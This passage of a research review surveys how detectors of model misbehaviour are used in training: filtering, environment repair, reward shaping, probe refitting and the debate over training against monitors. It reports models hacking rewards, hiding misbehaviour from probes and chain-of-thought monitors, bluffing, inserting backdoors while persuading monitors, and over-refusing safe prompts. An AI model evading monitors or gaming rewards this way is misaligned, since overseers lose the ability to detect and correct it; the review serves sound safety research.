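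The study also has some evidence on whether these interventions damage interpretability tools. After filtering or reward shaping, a vector for refusal still controlled how often the model refused, whereas steering weakened that control. The test measured only the vector's ability to steer the model, and a probe's accuracy could change even if that ability did not. With DPO on stored pairs, the policy cannot explore ways past the detector, so reward shaping may be much closer to filtering than its place in the order suggests.

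### Flagging examples with persona vectors

The persona vectors that Chen and colleagues proposed for preventative steering can also select training data. A developer who worries about a particular trait, such as sycophancy, extracts its vector v and calculates a projection difference for each example:

projection difference = (h_sample − h_base)·v

Here h_sample is the average activation on the response in the dataset, and h_base is the average on the response the base model would give to the same prompt. Subtracting h_base accounts for prompts that produce a high reading whatever the answer. For example, a villain's speech in a play will score high on "evil" even if the base model writes it. If the response in the dataset scores 4 and the base model's response scores 3, training on the example pulls the model only slightly towards the trait. If the base model's response scores 0 instead,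 there is a much stronger reason to remove the example.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this measure picks out individual examples that are likely to shift a model's character, including some that a language-model filter misses. That is plausible because the filter checks whether a text looks objectionable, while the projection difference estimates how far the text would shift this particular model.

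The method finds only traits that someone has thought to name, and only to the extent that a single direction captures them. It would have missed the fish, because nobody would have put that on a list of traits. The clusters in *Anatomy of Post-Training* don't require such a list, but people still have to look through them and notice what is wrong.

### Clean samples from a model that hacked

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a filtering experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). They trained a model with no countermeasures against reward hacking, collected its rollouts, filtered out the hacks and trained another model on the rest. The second model still hacked and was misaligned.

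The simplest explanation is that the filter missed some hacks. But the experiment with perfect labels showed that samples without hacks can also make a model more inclined to hack, perhaps because their reasoning focuses on the tests. A stricter filter that also checked the reasoning could remove such samples.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests another explanation, subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Researchers have found this mainly when both models start from the same weights. Imitating any output of the first model then moves the second slightly towards it in every respect, including its tendency to hack. If so, no filter that judges samples one at a time can solve the problem, because no individual sample contains anything wrong. Training a model with different starting weights on the same samples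 would help distinguish these explanations. Hacks that the filter missed and suspicious reasoning should affect that model too, but a subliminal trait should mostly disappear.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to remove such a trait without knowing what it is. The method compares the weight updates that several datasets produce and estimates the trait from the direction those updates share. Developers first amplify this direction until the model brings up the trait in unrelated conversations, which reveals what it is. They then build a behavioural test for the trait and adjust the correction until the test no longer detects it. Because the correction is chosen by its score on that one test, developers should use a different test to confirm that the trait is gone.

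The essay cites evidence that filtering rollouts may still be worthwhile if the model that wrote them rarely hacked. It also notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues did not try dropping hacks during reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show that doing so would fail in the same way. If hacks are dropped during training, the policy may never develop a strong habit of hacking, whereas their first model had fully developed one before anyone filtered its outputs.

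### Halting a run to repair it

Developers can make the source cleaner by repairing the environments that teach the model to hack. One cautious procedure keeps the detector out of the reward altogether:

1. During reinforcement learning, the program runs a reward-hacking detector on the rollouts and plots its readings over time.
2. When the curve rises, developers halt the run.
3. They find the batches in which it rose and list the environments that those batches used. Among these, they look for tasks that the model could not do before and now does very well.
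4. They read the model's responses to those tasks and work out how it is cheating.
5. They close the loophole there and in every other environment that has it. They also build a classifier for this way of cheating, and check what else the model has suddenly become able to solve.
6. They go back to a checkpoint from before the hacking began and continue with the repaired environments.
7. They repeat the procedure when the curve next rises.

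Developers need to return to an earlier checkpoint because the model has already learned to hack by the time the curve rises. Closing the loophole alone would end the reward for the hack, but whatever else the model learned along with it might persist.

Two of these checks don't depend on the original detector, so they can lead developers to flaws it missed. A sudden jump in the solve rate can reveal a loophole even if the detector flags none of the responses, although some jumps will be real progress. The classifier in step 5 only has to recognise a known trick, such as a redefined run_tests(), which is much easier than recognising cheating in general.

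No update in this procedure rewards the model for getting past the detector, but supporters go too far in concluding that the model could therefore end up with undetectable hacks only by chance. An environment that still has a loophole rewards hacks that exploit it, including those the detector misses. Developers also abandon each run in which hacking becomes visible and keep the one in which it doesn't. Like checkpoint selection, this can favour hidden hacking, especially if developers adjust environments until the curve stays flat without finding out how the model cheated.

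### A repair at OpenAI

In the most fully documented recent repair, OpenAI found the cause of a verbal habit without looking inside the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4 the habit was more obvious and was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, an option users could choose, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin".

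OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined. Searching for words and comparing rewards is enough to confirm this cause, so removing that reward counts as a repair in the sense used here.

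The habit had already spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions of creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI also used some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, so the habit could pass from one round of training to another. When a company reuses outputs this way, its datasets are no longer independent of its models, and filtering each generation's data begins to resemble slow screening.

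OpenAI therefore both removed the faulty reward and filtered out training data with creature words. Even this simple filter needed some judgement, because most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. The repair came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt in its coding tool Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures, which left the weights unchanged.

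### White-box evidence at Anthropic

It is harder to find public cases where evidence from a model's internals led a laboratory to change its data or environments. The nearest come from Anthropic, whose *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes monitoring during training that closely resembles the first steps of halt-and-repair. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model and checked that it still reconstructed the activations of other snapshots well. They identified features for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and searched a fraction of the post-training transcripts for them. Claude then sorted through the flagged transcripts for notable cases.

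One class of features for test awareness responded, for genuine reasons, to about one in every 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. These transcripts came from particular kinds of environment. One environment was meant to teach the model not to encourage users in escalating emotional conversations. Anthropic had written many of the model's earlier turns, and the model began to suspect a test. Other environments had broken tasks. One required the model to use an empty database, and another required it to prove a false theorem.

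These are good candidates for repair, because a developer can open the database or check the theorem without a detector. But Anthropic's description of the finding doesn't mention changes to the environments. The model also usually stated its suspicion in its reasoning, so a monitor that read only the text might have found the same faults. For the same system card, Anthropic used a text-based method that serves much the same purpose: another model summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated each summary for worrying behaviour.

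Activations were more useful in a case where the text contained few clues. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept next door, and the model replied in Russian. Anthropic examined five such transcripts with an activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe activations in words. In each, the model had inferred a native language for the user long before it wrote anything in that language.

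Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* adds that a related tool, which also translates activations into text, helped researchers discover the training data that caused the switching. Tracing a reading of the activations to a cause in the data is the central step of a white-box repair. A complete repair would also require evidence that Anthropic corrected the data and that this stopped the switching. The same tool revealed that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection while it cheated on a training task. A reading like this could start such a repair.

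A flag can also suggest the wrong cause. In one of Anthropic's tests, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so researchers suspected a deliberate lie. They traced how the model's features had influenced one another and the output, and found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and that this earlier result had outweighed the tool's. The model's activations represented the answer as deceptive only after it had been given. Penalising the deception features would therefore have meant training against a sign that appeared after the mistake. A developer who knew the cause could instead add tasks that require the model to report surprising tool results accurately.

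It is hard to prove that a repair worked, even when it did. An early snapshot of Opus 4.6 occasionally referred to instructions from a fictional company that appears in Anthropic's published research. The final model did this much less often, although Anthropic had done nothing to prevent it. If Anthropic had deleted some suspicious data in the meantime, the deletion would have appeared to work. The activation oracle also showed that the final model still connected the prompt with the fictional company, although its responses no longer mentioned it. To show that a repair worked, developers would need to compare the repaired run with one that continued from the same checkpoint without the repair.

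### A hundred flawed environments

To test the claim that repair is harmless, suppose a developer has 1,000 training environments, 100 of which have a loophole. The detector exposes 70 of these with no false alarms, and the developer repairs them all. The 30 that remain are the ones whose hacks the detector misses.

The repairs have reduced the harm, since 70 environments no longer reward hacking. A penalty would have left all 100 loopholes open, and the policy could have searched each of them for a hack that the detector misses. But the detector is now less informative. Before the repairs, a randomly chosen environment had a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and one without a flag had a 3.2 per cent chance (30 out of 930). After the repairs, a randomly chosen environment has a 3 per cent chance, and the absence of a flag doesn't change that figure because the detector no longer flags any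 environment. Its recall on the remaining flaws is zero, although nobody has trained against it or changed its weights.

The same applies to the trained model. Before the repairs, a model that had learned to hack would almost certainly have set off the detector. Now a model could learn to hack in the 30 remaining environments without raising the curve, so the rule for halting the run would never apply. A flat curve, which used to be good evidence against hacking, is therefore poor evidence after the repairs.

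The harm may also have shrunk by less than 70 per cent. Rewriting the responses to 5 per cent of prompts put goblins into half of a model's answers, and a reward that OpenAI applied only under one personality also affected the others. If hacking generalises similarly, a model could learn from 30 environments much of what it would have learned from 100.

Hidden flaws can also accumulate. If each new generation of models brings another 100 flawed environments, and developers keep the old ones, then 30, 60 and 90 hidden flaws remain after three rounds of repair, even though the detector gives a clean reading after each round. Repairing is still much better than doing nothing, which would leave 300 flaws by then. If half of the missed environments share a loophole with a repaired one, searching for similar loopholes elsewhere would reduce the hidden flaws after the third round from 90 to 45.

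A developer can estimate how many flaws are left by running a second detector before making any repairs. Suppose it exposes 60 environments, of which the first detector also exposed 42. If the two detectors make independent errors, the total number of flaws is about

70 × 60/42 = 100

Together the detectors have found 88 environments, so about 12 remain. But if the detectors share blind spots, they will mostly find the same environments. With an overlap of 56, the formula gives a total of 75. The developer has then found 74 and expects to find one more, but 26 remain.

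Developers can also estimate the detector's recall by planting known loopholes in some environments, as Goodfire planted goblins to check its method. If the detector exposes 14 of 20 planted loopholes, its recall is about 70 per cent. That figure is reliable only if the planted loopholes resemble the unknown ones, but developers will naturally plant the kinds they already know about.

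## Conditions that matter as much as the type of intervention

The order of interventions doesn't always predict which models end up misbehaving. Fel and colleagues nearly eliminated cheating in the arithmetic game with the strongest intervention in the order, while most of Cundy and Gleave's GRPO policies learned to lie undetected under a weaker one. The experiments differ in many ways, but much of the contrast is probably because the arithmetic game offered an easy way to earn full reward without cheating, whereas Cundy and Gleave's rewards favoured any lie that the detector missed.

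### Rewards that conflict with each other

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, turned this kind of difference into a prediction that developers can make before training. Their framework concerns chains of thought and splits the reward into two parts:

R = R_output + R_CoT

R_output depends only on the final output, such as whether code passes its tests. R_CoT depends only on the text of the chain of thought, such as a penalty from a monitor. The output reward makes the model do whatever reasoning leads to a good output, while the other reward only restricts the words it writes on the way. The two can relate in three ways:

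- They are in conflict if no text with a high R_CoT can describe the reasoning that R_output requires. This is the case if a model must hack the tests to earn the output reward and loses reward for writing about the hack.
- They are orthogonal if some text can do both. A model that earns extra reward for writing in capitals can still announce its hack in capitals.
- They are aligned if text with a high R_CoT pushes the model towards reasoning that also improves the output, as when a reward penalises flawed steps in a derivation.

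The framework predicts that a chain of thought becomes less useful to a monitor under conflicting rewards, stays equally useful under orthogonal rewards, and becomes more useful under aligned rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this in two environments. In the first, the model had to track a series of coin flips and give the final state, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the coins. The second was a coding task with backdoors (hidden vulnerabilities), where the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor.

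Monitoring collapsed under conflicting rewards but continued to work well under the others. In the coin task, for example, a length penalty conflicted with the output reward because it forced the model to use abbreviations that no longer clearly showed what it was tracking. These results support the predicted harm from conflicting rewards better than the predicted benefit from aligned rewards, which mainly kept monitoring at a high level. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, which may explain why pressure on the chain of thought did not produce hidden reasoning in some earlier experiments.

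*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* applies the framework to common practices. Its author guesses that rewarding legible reasoning is roughly orthogonal to most output rewards, while penalising reasoning about reward hacks conflicts with them. Whether the second guess holds depends on the environment. In the LeetCode environment, hacking at first earns much more reward than honest work, so the penalty conflicts with the output reward. Once a developer has repaired the tests, that conflict disappears.

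The two parts of the reward are also harder to separate than they appear in the formula. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can still produce misleading reasoning, even though R_CoT is zero and so cannot conflict with the output reward. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise this to its reasoning. Also, because each token depends on the earlier ones, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case the output reward reinforces both.

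### Harder to break than the alternative is to learn

Nanda makes a related argument in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, but treats the problem as a matter of degree. Any intervention during training creates pressure to get around it, and gradient descent generally finds the easiest solution. The intervention therefore has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task. If the model could also do well by behaving as developers want, the intervention only has to be harder to break than that behaviour is to learn.

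Suppose an open hack has a loss of 0, an honest solution has a loss of 0.3, and a detector adds 1 to the loss of an open hack. If the lowest loss a hidden hack can reach is 0.5, the honest solution has the lowest loss overall. If the honest solution had a loss of 0.8 instead, the hidden hack would have the lowest loss, even though the detector is just as hard to fool. We therefore can't judge whether a detector is robust enough for training without knowing how hard the honest alternative is. We also can't predict the result of training from the final losses alone, because gradient descent may never reach a solution that requires many coordinated changes.

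Nanda expects interventions on a model's internals to work best when they shape how the model generalises, for example by making it learn a narrow bad habit instead of becoming misaligned in general. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty had this effect for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned when they trained for longer. The solution that is easiest to learn at the start of a run may therefore not remain the easiest.

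Developers can also make evasion harder by monitoring more than one stage of the model's work. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to insert backdoors into code without alerting monitors. The model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors when the monitor saw only the code, and to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also saw the reasoning. When Anthropic trained it against both monitors at once, the model couldn't use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the monitor that saw the reasoning. The task directly rewarded evasion, so a conflict gives a model a reason to evade but not necessarily the ability. Current models are much more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and might find a way to evade both monitors.

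### From text to activations

Part of the framework also applies to activations, where it again matters whether the task rewards what the detector penalises. In Fel and colleagues' linear model, for example, a concept that developers have removed returns only if it helps with the task.

The reassuring half of the framework applies less well to probes. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that language models start out writing transparent reasoning and stop only under strong pressure. No similar tendency keeps a concept on the direction that a probe reads. As in the two-number model, a gradient through the probe can move the concept off that direction without affecting the output, even when the task gives the model no reason to misbehave.

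This appears to have happened in the arithmetic game, where the original probe failed even though the policy had almost stopped cheating. Conflict with the task may therefore predict whether the behaviour survives training, but not whether the probe still works.

### Frozen and retrained detectors

Nanda worries more about refitting the probe during training than about keeping it frozen, because developers could probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one. But he concedes that refitting during training would probably make the intervention more effective.

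In Fel and colleagues' experiment with bird images, when they penalised dependence on a fixed background direction, the model began to represent the background along a new one. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps was fast enough to follow this change, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 85 to 95 per cent.

A commenter on Nanda's essay disputed his caution by dividing the possible outcomes into three:

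- The representations don't shift, and the model behaves as intended.
- The representations shift, but a new probe can follow them.
- The representations shift in a way that no new probe of the same kind can follow.

Nanda is willing to take this gamble once, so he presumably thinks the third outcome unlikely, but he would rather not gamble again after the second outcome. The commenter objected that this doesn't follow. A concept that has moved from one linear direction to another will probably move again, but most likely to yet another linear direction, so the commenter saw no greater risk of it becoming unreadable. Nanda replied that repeated refitting would eventually break the ability to probe.

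The commenter is right about a single refit, but the risk grows with repeated refits. If each refit had an independent 1 per cent chance of ending in the third outcome, the chance of that happening at least once in 100 refits would be 63 per cent. However, an experiment by Fel and colleagues suggests that the interval between refits can matter more than their number.

One study trained a small network on a task where an unwanted feature was useful. The best possible accuracy was 80.6 per cent with the feature and 65.2 per cent without it. At regular intervals, the study refitted the direction that encoded the feature and removed that direction with a projection. With 20 or more steps between refits, the network rebuilt a linear encoding each time, and a linear probe explained at least 90 per cent of the variation in the feature. With ten steps or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4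 per cent, but a nonlinear probe explained 99 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 80 per cent even after a fresh removal, so the network was still using the feature.

At the short intervals, the network had stored roughly the product of the unwanted feature and a legitimate one. Suppose the unwanted feature u and the legitimate feature c are each +1 or −1, independently and equally often. The product uc then has the same average whether u is +1 or −1, so a linear probe can't detect u. A later layer with access to c can still recover u, because uc·c = u, but it has to be nonlinear to do this. When the researchers removed the nonlinear block above the projection, the hidden code remained, but accuracy fell to 50 per cent.

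The interval between refits matters because the two encodings grow at different speeds. A linear encoding returns quickly after each removal, but the next removal deletes it. The product encoding grows slowly, but linear removals don't affect it, so with frequent refits it eventually replaces the linear one. With refits every 20 steps, the feature was still linearly readable after 6,000 steps, or about 300 refits. This supports Nanda's concern about frequent refitting, though the evidence is one run of a toy network with a projection instead of a detector penalty. The result also shows that the commenter's third outcome depends on the kind of probe, since a nonlinear probe could still read the feature.

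Fel and colleagues found no such effect in language models. They trained against a harmfulness probe using gradients through it, and either kept the probe fixed or refitted it after every update. The original probe deteriorated about equally in both cases, and a new linear probe still worked well. These runs may have been too short for a nonlinear code to develop. The task also didn't reward harmful answers, so training put less pressure on the model to hide them than it put on the toy network to hide its feature.

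### Reading the live policy or a frozen copy

A detector that reads a frozen copy gives the policy no reward for representation evasion, but it is less clear whether this protects the probe in practice. Fel and colleagues compared two arrangements in their harmfulness experiment, both using the detector's score as a reward with no gradients through it. In one, they recomputed the harmfulness direction on the live policy after every update. In the other, they took both the direction and the activations from a frozen copy.

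The original probe held up equally well whether the detector read a frozen copy of the model or the live policy. In both cases, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.84 on Mistral and to 0.85 on Llama. Whether gradients passed through the detector mattered far more in these runs than which model it read, which supports placing gradients through a detector at the top of the order. However, each setting was run only once, and Wong and colleagues' penalties did cause drift when their probe read the live policy, so a frozen copy is still the more cautious choice.

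Another of their results seems to favour frozen copies more strongly. They gave policies trained on the arithmetic game a set of chess puzzles, with a forbidden file that contained the solution. The base model opened the file in 30 per cent of episodes, and the policies trained with a probe or direction did so in at most 0.4 per cent. Policies whose score had come from a frozen model solved 71 per cent of the puzzles honestly, compared with 48 to 60 per cent for those scored on their own activations. But the frozen model here was a different, larger one, Qwen3.6-35B, so its size may explain the advantage.

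The policy's representations can still change during training when the detector runs on a frozen copy of the model. With rewards from a frozen copy, Mistral's harmfulness direction rotated by about 50 degrees, although the original probe kept working. The two-number model shows how a probe can keep working after such a rotation. If a dishonest response moves from h = (3, 0) to h = (2, 2.4), the direction from honest to dishonest responses turns by 50 degrees. The probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −1 then gives the dishonest response a score of 1 instead of 2, still well above the honest score of −1.

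A frozen copy can't prevent semantic evasion either. When Fel and colleagues trained a policy against one for longer, it began to answer with long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores. Even the checkpoints they selected refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe prompts, compared with 2 to 10 per cent for those trained with gradients through the probe.

Some questions also require examining the live policy. For example, when a model screens job applicants, a separate model can tell that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the screening model's score depends on it, because that dependence exists only in the screening model's computation.

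### How much a probe decays without a penalty

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide a baseline for how much reinforcement learning alone can damage a probe. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model sets of facts and rules and asked whether a goal followed from them. The model could answer that the goal followed and give a proof, or answer that it didn't and list everything that did.

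The reward was designed to make bluffing attractive. A model received b for claiming, without a valid proof, that a goal was derivable, and r for correctly demonstrating that it wasn't. If the model's demonstrations succeed with probability p, bluffing has the higher expected reward when pr is less than b. Many models trained under such rewards ended up claiming that almost every goal was derivable.

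Before this training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to tell derivable goals from underivable ones. It read the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer, and was 99 per cent accurate. It therefore detects whether a goal is derivable, not whether the model is being deceptive, although a developer could catch a bluff by comparing the probe's output with the model's answer. The researchers then applied the probe unchanged to the trained models and also fitted new probes.

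| Models after reinforcement learning | Original probe, original threshold | Original probe, AUROC | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten that collapsed into bluffing | 51–73% accurate | 0.92–0.99 | 97.5–99% accurate |
| Those that ended honest | 91–99.6% accurate | 0.99–1.00 | 97.5–99.6% accurate |

In the models that bluffed, the scores for underivable goals had risen, and most were now above the original threshold. They were still well below the scores for derivable goals, so raising the threshold would have restored most of the lost accuracy. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that these models still represent the truth but no longer report it.

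Ordinary reinforcement learning can reduce a probe's accuracy at a fixed threshold from 99 per cent to near chance. We therefore learn little from a similar drop after training with a penalty unless we also check whether the probe still ranks cases correctly. By that measure, the gradients in the harmfulness experiment did much more damage, since the original probe's AUROC eventually fell to 0.30, which no new threshold could repair.

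In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, the policy never learned to hack, but the probe still lost much of its recall. The baseline also makes this result more worrying, because models that ended up honest in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment kept an accurate probe. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in recall, although the two experiments used different models, tasks and probes.

A deception probe might decay more than this baseline implies. Bottman and Oblomkov still gave full reward for valid proofs, which encouraged the model to keep track of what was derivable. Training may not similarly encourage a model that lies to keep representing its dishonesty in a readable form.

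### Which other detectors survive

When training has damaged a detector, a developer can try to replace it. Fel and colleagues order the options by how much of the original probe they change: reusing it, fitting a new linear probe at the same layer, fitting a nonlinear probe at that layer, reading another layer, and using another model to read the text. Using another model can detect bad behaviour, but it doesn't show that the concept is still readable inside the trained model.

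A new linear probe for the same concept has worked in most experiments so far. In the harmfulness experiment, nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC higher than the new linear probe, about the same gap as in a run without a harmfulness penalty. An old probe at another layer is a much less reliable backup. The harmfulness penalty acted at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards because the gradient passed through all the layers below 19.

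These tests are easier for new probes than real use would be. Fel and colleagues measured accuracy by running the trained models over stored texts, including rollouts from the base model. The results show that the concept is still readable in familiar texts, but not that a new probe would recognise whatever evasive texts a policy has learned to write. Fitting a new probe also requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which are hard to collect if the policy now hides it.

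We know less about probes for other concepts. Nanda thinks they may well survive, but that the choice of concept matters. Training a model to write code without unnecessary error handling worries him little, but he thinks training against reward hacking might damage the detection of deception in general. According to Bottman and Oblomkov's review of earlier work, *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that after reinforcement learning, new probes for the task's own domain still separated hacked code from honest code, while new probes for deception in general did much worse. The general probes may simply have been a poor match for that kind of hack. Whatever the reason, a developer shouldn't rely on a general deception probe to replace a lost probe for a specific behaviour.

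A monitor that reads the text can safely replace a probe only if the policy evaded the probe by changing its representations. Semantic evasion may defeat both the probe and the monitor, just as it carried over between judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Nanda doesn't know whether training against a probe would also break activation oracles.

Training a model can also make several kinds of monitoring tool work better at once. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to increase the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, a measure of how much each reveals about the other. In three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, this restored most or all of the lost monitor performance. In models without this damage, it helped both chain-of-thought monitors and activation probes predict unsafe behaviour.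 The objective contained no detector of bad behaviour, so training did not reward the models for fooling one.

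## Which interventions are tolerable: the positions and their reasons

Training on a detector has produced honest models, models that hide their misbehaviour, and honest models whose probe no longer works. Developers have to choose an intervention before they know which result they will get, so people who accept the same evidence still disagree about which interventions are tolerable.

### Refusing to train on the tool

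Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on outputs, never on the method that produces them or on the tool that reads that method. Even the possibility of evasion makes a low score hard to trust, so the rule doesn't depend on evasion being certain. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Mowshowitz calling the optimisation pressure from such a tool "precious" and asking developers to use it wisely. With a flat ban, developers facing a release date also don't have to judge whether a particular probe is robust enough.

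The ban covers gradients through the detector, reward shaping and screening. Data filtering is borderline, since the flags are used to choose training data but not to score the model. Environment repair seems compatible with the ban, because reward in the repaired environment still depends only on outputs.

A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, replies that outputs are a proxy too, since good behaviour in training only stands in for good behaviour when the stakes are high. The commenter sees no strong principle that would allow training on behaviour but forbid training on a chain of thought. According to the essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth also opposes training against detectors of bad outputs, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder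 to find. He would rather understand a network's concepts well enough to write the intended goal into it directly. Nobody can do this yet, and the essay's author suspects that later training would undo the edit. Developers who train models today therefore have to train on some proxy and choose which ones to leave out.

### Keeping a test in reserve

In *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott calls training on a misalignment detector "doomed" but validating with one a good idea, based on his calculation about discarding models that fail. He was answering the view that a company that detects misalignment can only pause AI development or train against the detector. He replies that it can also discard the model and try another idea. His position therefore allows checkpoint selection and does not rule out repair.

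*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, the reply to his essay, objects that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, so training and validation measures don't form two separate groups. It argues that some proxies are better used in training and others are better held out for validation. The proxies developers leave out of training still matter, because they determine how well developers can measure alignment afterwards.

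The safety researcher Bronson Schoen, in a comment on Nanda's essay, chooses which signal to keep out of training by its place in the causal chain. If developers train only on behaviour, they can look upstream at the chain of thought for problems that the outputs don't show, and further upstream at the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nowhere further upstream to look, and obfuscated activations would explain the result just as well as honesty. Schoen's position therefore allows heavy optimisation of outputs but rules out training on activations unless the developer has another detector that this training hasn't compromised.

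*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* credits Kokotajlo with the best statement of this red line. In his comment, he says that developers need some test of what the model is really thinking, and that they must not train on that test or on anything remotely similar. He names the chain of thought as the best candidate. Kokotajlo has also argued against combining rewards for approved reasoning with rewards for results. He expects that rewarding only approved reasoning would be fairly safe but wouldn't produce the most capable models, and that rewarding only results would produce hacks that are visible in the chain of thought. Combining the two creates the kind of conflict that Kaufmann and colleagues studied.

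*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* would allow training on interpretability tools under certain conditions instead of banning it. A company that did this would have to run its evaluations on the version of the model from before that training, and make that version as available as the new one. Outsiders could then study a model that had not learned to get past the tools. But if the earlier version misbehaves, that doesn't show whether the extra training fixed the problem or hid it.

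### Using internals to shape what a model learns

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda defends this research partly because developers can't easily specify some things through behaviour, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it knew it was in training. Two models can differ in these ways but produce the same outputs, so they would get the same reward if it depended only on outputs. He also complains of "an isolated demand for rigor", because all training optimises some proxy, yet current convention treats this as fine for behaviour, bad for chains of thought and too much trouble for activations. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat them differently. He sets no limit on research, but he doesn't know whether using these methods in frontier models would do more good than harm.

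A commenter replied that critics objected to a business plan, not to research. The commenter expected Goodfire to sell training on internals to frontier AI companies, because it was hard to see how else its investors expected it to make more than $1.2 billion in future profits. Nanda answered that there were only about five such customers, and that none would pay much more than the cost of redoing the research, which he didn't expect to exceed about $25 million. The commenter was relieved but wanted to see who the customers turned out to be. In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and published a reproduction of its probe-reward method that was run on Silico.

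Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, goes further, arguing that developers would have more control if they could see what each example teaches a model and intervene during training. Currently, they train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and train again. Models also learn things nobody intended from every dataset, as when narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment, and developers have to guess what these are and test for them later.

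Goodfire accepts that naive training through a probe only teaches the model to fool the probe. It therefore separates methods by whether they work against gradient descent, a distinction that does not follow the order of interventions. It calls its proposed split between tools for training and tools for testing hypothetical, and wants extensive testing before anyone relies on that split in a frontier training run.

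### A defence from human compassion

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models, unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. He defends training on interpretability signals for a different kind of system, one modelled on the human brain. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes infers that an innate reward responds to beliefs inside the brain's learned model of the world. Compassion would then be a natural example of training on an interpretability signal.

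Byrnes distinguishes beliefs from desires to explain why people don't learn to hide such beliefs from the reward. In his simplified model, beliefs change when the senses contradict a prediction. Desires are scores that the brain gives to thoughts and plans, and rewards change only these scores. The interpretability signal comes from the beliefs, but the resulting reward updates the desires, so no gradient pushes the beliefs towards a form that the signal misses. In a language model trained against a probe, such a gradient undermines the probe.

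Byrnes later qualified this. If the system already has two deceptive plans and only one sets off a probe, the reward will make the undetected plan more common, and may also gradually improve a half-formed version of it. Keeping beliefs and desires apart therefore blocks representation evasion but not semantic evasion, much as running a detector on a frozen copy does. People can similarly avoid their own compassion, for example by changing the channel when a famine is on the news. Byrnes acknowledges that human social instincts are less reliably kind in practice than in theory.

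Language models don't store beliefs and desires separately. One commenter suggested using gradient routing, the method that Ward and colleagues used, to restrict updates based on interpretability to the parameters responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether such parameters exist. Another proposed letting an automated process improve a written prompt instead of the weights. People would read the finished prompt and then accept it, edit it or start again. The process would get no feedback on alignment before then, so it would have nothing to evade. This works only as long as people understand the prompt as well as the model does.

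### How strongly the task rewards the behaviour

On another view, no fixed line separates tolerable interventions from intolerable ones. Training on a detector does more harm when the pressure towards the unwanted feature is stronger, and when the model can more easily disguise that feature without damaging its own reasoning. Resistance to shutdown is hard to train away because staying on helps a system achieve almost any long-term goal, so training may keep recreating the tendency. A shortcut that is barely better than honest work is much easier to remove, especially early in training. On this view, anyone who wants to train on a probe should be able to explain why the features it reads would survive optimisation better than the misbehaviour would.

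Two experiments that *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reviews fit this view. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four models on coding tasks that gave them an incentive to hardcode the answers to tests. With a large enough detector penalty and strong enough KL regularisation, the policies stayed honest and passed all the tests as often as policies trained with no incentive to hack. In *RL-Obfuscation*, by contrast, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful responses that a probe missed, so no harmless policy could earn the reward. About 30 per cent of the evasion came from changed representations, although no gradients passed through the probe. Probes that scored tokens one by one were vulnerable, but those that took the maximum over all tokens or used attention were robust.

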